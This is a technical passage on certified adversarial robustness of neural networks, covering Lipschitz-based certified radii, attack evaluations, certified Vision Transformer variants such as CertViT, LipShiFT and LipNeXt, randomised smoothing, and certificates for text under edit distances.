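The certified radius is therefore M / (√2 · L).

With a margin of 1 and L = 10, the certified radius is about 0.07. If an image stores colour values between 0 and 1 in steps of 1/255, this covers a change of 18 steps in a single value. With the same margin and L = 10⁶, the radius is about 0.0000007, or 5,500 times smaller than one step. The certificate is still true, but it covers no other image the format can store. At this margin, that happens once L exceeds about 180.

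A large margin guarantees little robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is small. *Lipschitz Thinking* compares two classifiers on the same photograph. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but moving the input by about 0.07 could change its decision. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24, which by the formula requires a margin of only 0.34.

A certificate guarantees that a decision is stable, but the decision can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model both classifies correctly and certifies at a chosen radius. The usual radius for small images is 36/255, or about 0.14. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a 32 × 32 image, alters each value by about two thirds of a step on the 0–255 scale.

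### What an attack test adds

An attack test searches for a harmful change to the input. FGSM takes a single step in a direction computed from the gradient. PGD takes several smaller steps and returns to the allowed region after each one. AutoAttack combines four attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients. A successful attack proves the model isn't robust at that input, but if every attack fails, a better one might still succeed. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack, provided both use the same distance and radius.

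This holds only if the certificate uses a valid upper bound on L. Many certifiers estimate spectral norms by power iteration, which can underestimate them. In the earlier example, using its first estimate of 2.55 instead of the true value of 3 would make the radius 18 per cent too large. *Lipschitz Thinking* also describes a demonstration that exploited flaws in a published certifier. The certifier certified 98.42 per cent of a set of handwritten digits, but attacks found adversarial examples within the radius for more than 1.58 per cent of them.

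### Certified Transformers and convolutional networks

*CertViT* (Gupta and Verma, 2023) was an early attempt to certify the robustness of Vision Transformers. It uses L2 attention and alternates, for each layer, between a step that shrinks the weights and a step that keeps the layer's outputs close to the original ones. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the Lipschitz bound for a small ViT from 8.2 × 10¹⁶ to 9.1. The ViT's accuracy was 75.1 per cent on unaltered test images, but its certified accuracy was only 33.1 per cent. With the same method, a small convolutional network had a bound of 1.9, an accuracy of 81.2 per cent on unaltered images and a certified accuracy of 69.1 per cent.

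The method was also applied to 14 Transformers pre-trained on ImageNet, and only the two smallest had a certified accuracy above zero. The bound for ViT-L was still 1.7 × 10⁹, so certifying an image at a radius of 36/255 would require a margin of about 340 million. Even the small bounds may be too low, because the method's description covers attention, convolutional and fully connected layers but doesn't mention LayerNorm, which can have a large Lipschitz constant.

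*LIPSHIFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) removes attention. Its network, LipShiFT, moves some of each token's coordinates to neighbouring positions. This shift only rearranges numbers, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. On CIFAR-10, LipShiFT certified 63.2 per cent of images and classified 65.0 per cent correctly under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy would lie between those two figures.

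However, Menon and colleagues take a questionable step in that certificate when they multiply the network's constant by one minus the dropout rate, the share of values that training randomly sets to zero. In the software they used, dropout does nothing after training, so it shouldn't lower the constant. At a rate of 0.6, this scaling would make every radius 2.5 times larger. They found that certified accuracy was highest at this rate, which they attribute to the scaling.

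The best results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), a network that combines shifts with orthogonal matrices, which preserve the Euclidean norm of every vector. Its activation function takes the absolute value of some coordinates, and its pooling step computes the Euclidean norm of each channel over all positions. All these operations have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

The table compares these networks with BRONet, a certified convolutional network from 2025, using the figures Hu and colleagues give for it. Each cell shows clean accuracy and certified accuracy at 36/255, in per cent, for models trained without synthetic images.

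| Network | How it mixes positions | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT | L2 attention | 75.1 / 33.1 | 46.2 / 9.1 | 36.3 / 2.3 | 57.9 / 21.7 |
| LipShiFT | Shifts | 71.8 / 63.2 | 43.3 / 34.1 | 36.2 / 28.1 | not reported |
| BRONet | Convolutions | 81.6 / 70.6 | 54.3 / 40.2 | 41.2 / 29.0 | 49.3 / 37.6 |
| LipNeXt | Shifts | 85.0 / 73.2 | 57.4 / 44.1 | 45.5 / 35.0 | 57.0 / 41.2 |

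Much of LipNeXt's lead comes from its size. Its ImageNet model has 2 billion parameters, compared with 86 million for BRONet. When both have about 65 million parameters, their certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 are close, at 71.2 per cent for LipNeXt and 70.6 per cent for BRONet. With generated training images, a LipNeXt model with 512 million parameters reached 92.7 per cent clean accuracy and 81.7 per cent certified accuracy.

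LipShiFT and LipNeXt borrow from the design of Transformers, but they have no attention logits or softmax. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, as of October 2026 nobody had certified a Transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Why attention is hard to certify

Wang and Ruan (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers via Cauchy Problem*, prove that a ViT has a finite Lipschitz constant because pixel values lie in a bounded range. A useful certificate also needs the constant to be small. If each of 12 attention layers has a bound of 21, as in the earlier example with t = 10, the product of the bounds is about 7 × 10¹⁵, and a margin of 1 gives a certified radius of about 10⁻¹⁶.

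Networks that certify well use layers that are equally sensitive at every input. An orthogonal matrix stretches every direction equally, so stacking such matrices avoids the misalignment that makes product bounds loose. Convolutions that treat each channel separately offer less freedom. Hu and colleagues prove that such a convolution preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with the sign reversed.

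Attention's sensitivity necessarily varies with its input. Uniform attention removes the differences between tokens, while attention to a single token can amplify a change in that token by the factor of √n described earlier. A certificate based on a global constant must use the worst-case sensitivity for every image.

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by treating the network as a black box. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote. If the two leading classes win shares p₁ and p₂ of the votes, the certified radius is

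(σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, this is about 0.64. The radius doesn't depend on the network's own constant, so the method works with dot-product attention. The drawbacks are that each decision takes many runs and that the guarantee holds only with high probability, because the shares are estimates.

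If the noise is added inside the network, the certificate again depends on a Lipschitz constant, that of the layers before the noise. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) compares two places to add it. Noise after the patch embedding, the linear step that turns image patches into tokens, behaved as the theory predicts. Noise after an attention block gave no certified robustness, and accuracy was the same at every noise level because the model had learned during training to absorb the noise.

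### JaSMin and Specformer under attack

Specformer penalises the largest singular values of the query, key and value matrices. JaSMin, a regulariser from Yudin and colleagues, acts on the attention weights instead. Its strict version (k = 0) pushes attention towards one-hot or uniform patterns. A less strict version (k = 10) also lets a token spread its attention evenly over ten or more others.

Yudin and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained ViT-B on CIFAR-100 with each penalty. The attacks could change every colour value by up to 2/255 or 4/255. A change of 2/255 in every value moves the image a Euclidean distance of 0.43, about three times the radius in the certificates above. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

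| Training | Clean | FGSM, 4/255 | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 91.1 | 39.9 | 27.5 | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| Specformer, all three matrices | 90.1 | 37.7 | 28.1 | 12.6 | 3.1 |
| JaSMin, k = 0 | 88.8 | 41.4 | 32.6 | 18.9 | 3.6 |
| JaSMin, k = 10 | 91.1 | 42.3 | 30.3 | 15.5 | 2.5 |

The strict version of JaSMin raised accuracy under the stronger PGD attack by 5.8 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points. The gain under AutoAttack was only 1.5 points. With both attacks at a budget of 2/255, its accuracy was 32.6 per cent under PGD and 3.6 per cent under AutoAttack, so most of the robustness that PGD suggested wasn't real. PGD took only four steps in these tests, which makes it a fairly weak attack.

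JaSMin considerably lowered the local Lipschitz constant of the network after the patch embedding, measured at the test images. Specformer hardly changed the average local constant. The small gain under AutoAttack shows that a lower local constant doesn't guarantee much robustness. The constant describes only the slope at the original image, and an attack moves away from that image. A lower constant also helps only if the margin doesn't shrink in proportion.

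Some of the improvement under PGD may come from the weak gradients of nearly one-hot attention, which make a harmful change hard for the attack to find even if one exists.

Wang and Ruan found a similar difference between attacks when they replaced self-attention in ViTs with a one-dimensional convolution. Self-attention gave higher accuracy than the convolution under FGSM but lower accuracy under PGD. The choice of attack can therefore change which architecture ranks as more robust.

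### When robustness helps and when it costs accuracy

If two inputs with different correct labels are less than 2r apart, no classifier can label both correctly and certify both at radius r. The two certified regions would overlap, and an input in the overlap would need two labels. If all classes are more than 2r apart, robustness need not reduce accuracy in principle. It can also help a model generalise, because each training example determines the decision for its neighbours as well. The cell-based bound of Xu and Mannor is built on this idea.

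Training for larger radii has greatly reduced accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained the same 2-billion-parameter architecture on ImageNet for two radii. The model trained for radius 36/255 had a clean accuracy of 57.0 per cent. The model trained for radius 1 had a clean accuracy of 41.0 per cent and certified 22.4 per cent of images at that radius. Hu and colleagues note that Lipschitz-certified models often underfit even small datasets, so a small generalisation gap can go with poor accuracy on both training and test data.

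In the extreme case, a strong penalty on the Lipschitz constant can make a text classifier almost a constant function. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, trained convolutional networks to classify film reviews as positive or negative. One network had a clean accuracy of 89.0 per cent without the penalty and 56.2 per cent with a strong one. The penalised network's certified accuracy was 55.7 per cent, close to its clean accuracy, because its output barely changed from one review to another. Always giving the same answer would also score 55.7 per cent.

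More training data can reduce the conflict between clean and certified accuracy. Without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5 to 85.0 per cent but lowered its certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 45.9 to 43.3 per cent. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to robust overfitting, in which robustness on the training images doesn't carry over to new ones. Adding generated images when training the larger model raised its clean accuracy to 88.2 per cent and its certified accuracy to 54.9 per cent. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 per cent to certified accuracy.

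Evidence that robustness itself improves clean accuracy is much weaker. None of these experiments shows a clear rise in clean accuracy from a robustness constraint alone. The gentler version of JaSMin improved robustness to every attack but left clean accuracy unchanged at 91.1 per cent.

### Distances between texts

A certificate for a language model needs a distance suited to text. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) points out that the usual Lipschitz constants don't apply directly to sequences of words, because they assume vectors of real numbers.

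The Hamming distance counts the positions at which two texts of the same length differ. *CluCERT* (2025) uses it to certify language models against a number of changed tokens. The Hamming distance doesn't cover insertions or deletions, because they change the length of the text. The Levenshtein distance covers both, since it is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. For example, the Levenshtein distance between "cat" and "cart" is 1, because they differ by one inserted letter.

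Abad Rocamora and colleagues built LipsLev, a character-level certifier for this distance. Inside the network, they use the ERP distance between sequences of token vectors. Each substitution adds the distance between the old and new vectors, and each insertion or deletion adds the length of the vector inserted or deleted. ERP resembles the matching distance from the section on pooling, but it respects token order. It also suits sum pooling, which LipsLev uses. If the gap between two class scores has Lipschitz constant G, a margin M gives a certified radius of M / G, rounded down to a whole number of edits. For example, a margin of 2.5 with G = 1 certifies two edits.

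On a collection of news articles, the best model had a clean accuracy of 74.8 per cent and a certified accuracy of 38.8 per cent at one edit and 13.9 per cent at two. Testing every text one edit away, up to 85,686 per article, showed that the true robust accuracy at one edit was 62.1 per cent, so the Lipschitz bound missed more than a third of the robust cases. Computing the bound took about 0.01 seconds per article, compared with 29 seconds for the full search.

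LipsLev doesn't cover Transformers. Dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant, and nobody has an equivalent result for attention in Levenshtein distance. Tokenisers add another difficulty. They join characters into larger units, so changing one character can alter several tokens.

Random deletion avoids these obstacles for text, as Gaussian noise does for images. *CERT-ED* (2024) classifies many copies of a text after deleting each token with a fixed probability p, then takes a vote. If two texts are r edits apart, the edited tokens all disappear with probability p^r, leaving identical copies. The vote share of any class can therefore change by at most 1 − p^r. With p = 0.9 and a winning share of 0.95, the winner keeps a majority after up to five edits. But at this deletion rate, the classifier gets only about a tenth of the text in each copy.

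Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the deletion rate depend on the length of the text, since longer texts can usually lose a larger share of their tokens. They report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by roughly a million, so this growth corresponds to only about five more edits.

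All these distances ignore meaning. Inserting "not" into "the film was good" changes only one word, but it should change the classifier's answer. A model that certifies the original review against every one-word edit must get the edited one wrong. This matters less for long texts, where one edit rarely changes the overall meaning. In the experiments of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, the film reviews that LipsLev could certify were longer on average (127 characters) than the others (98).
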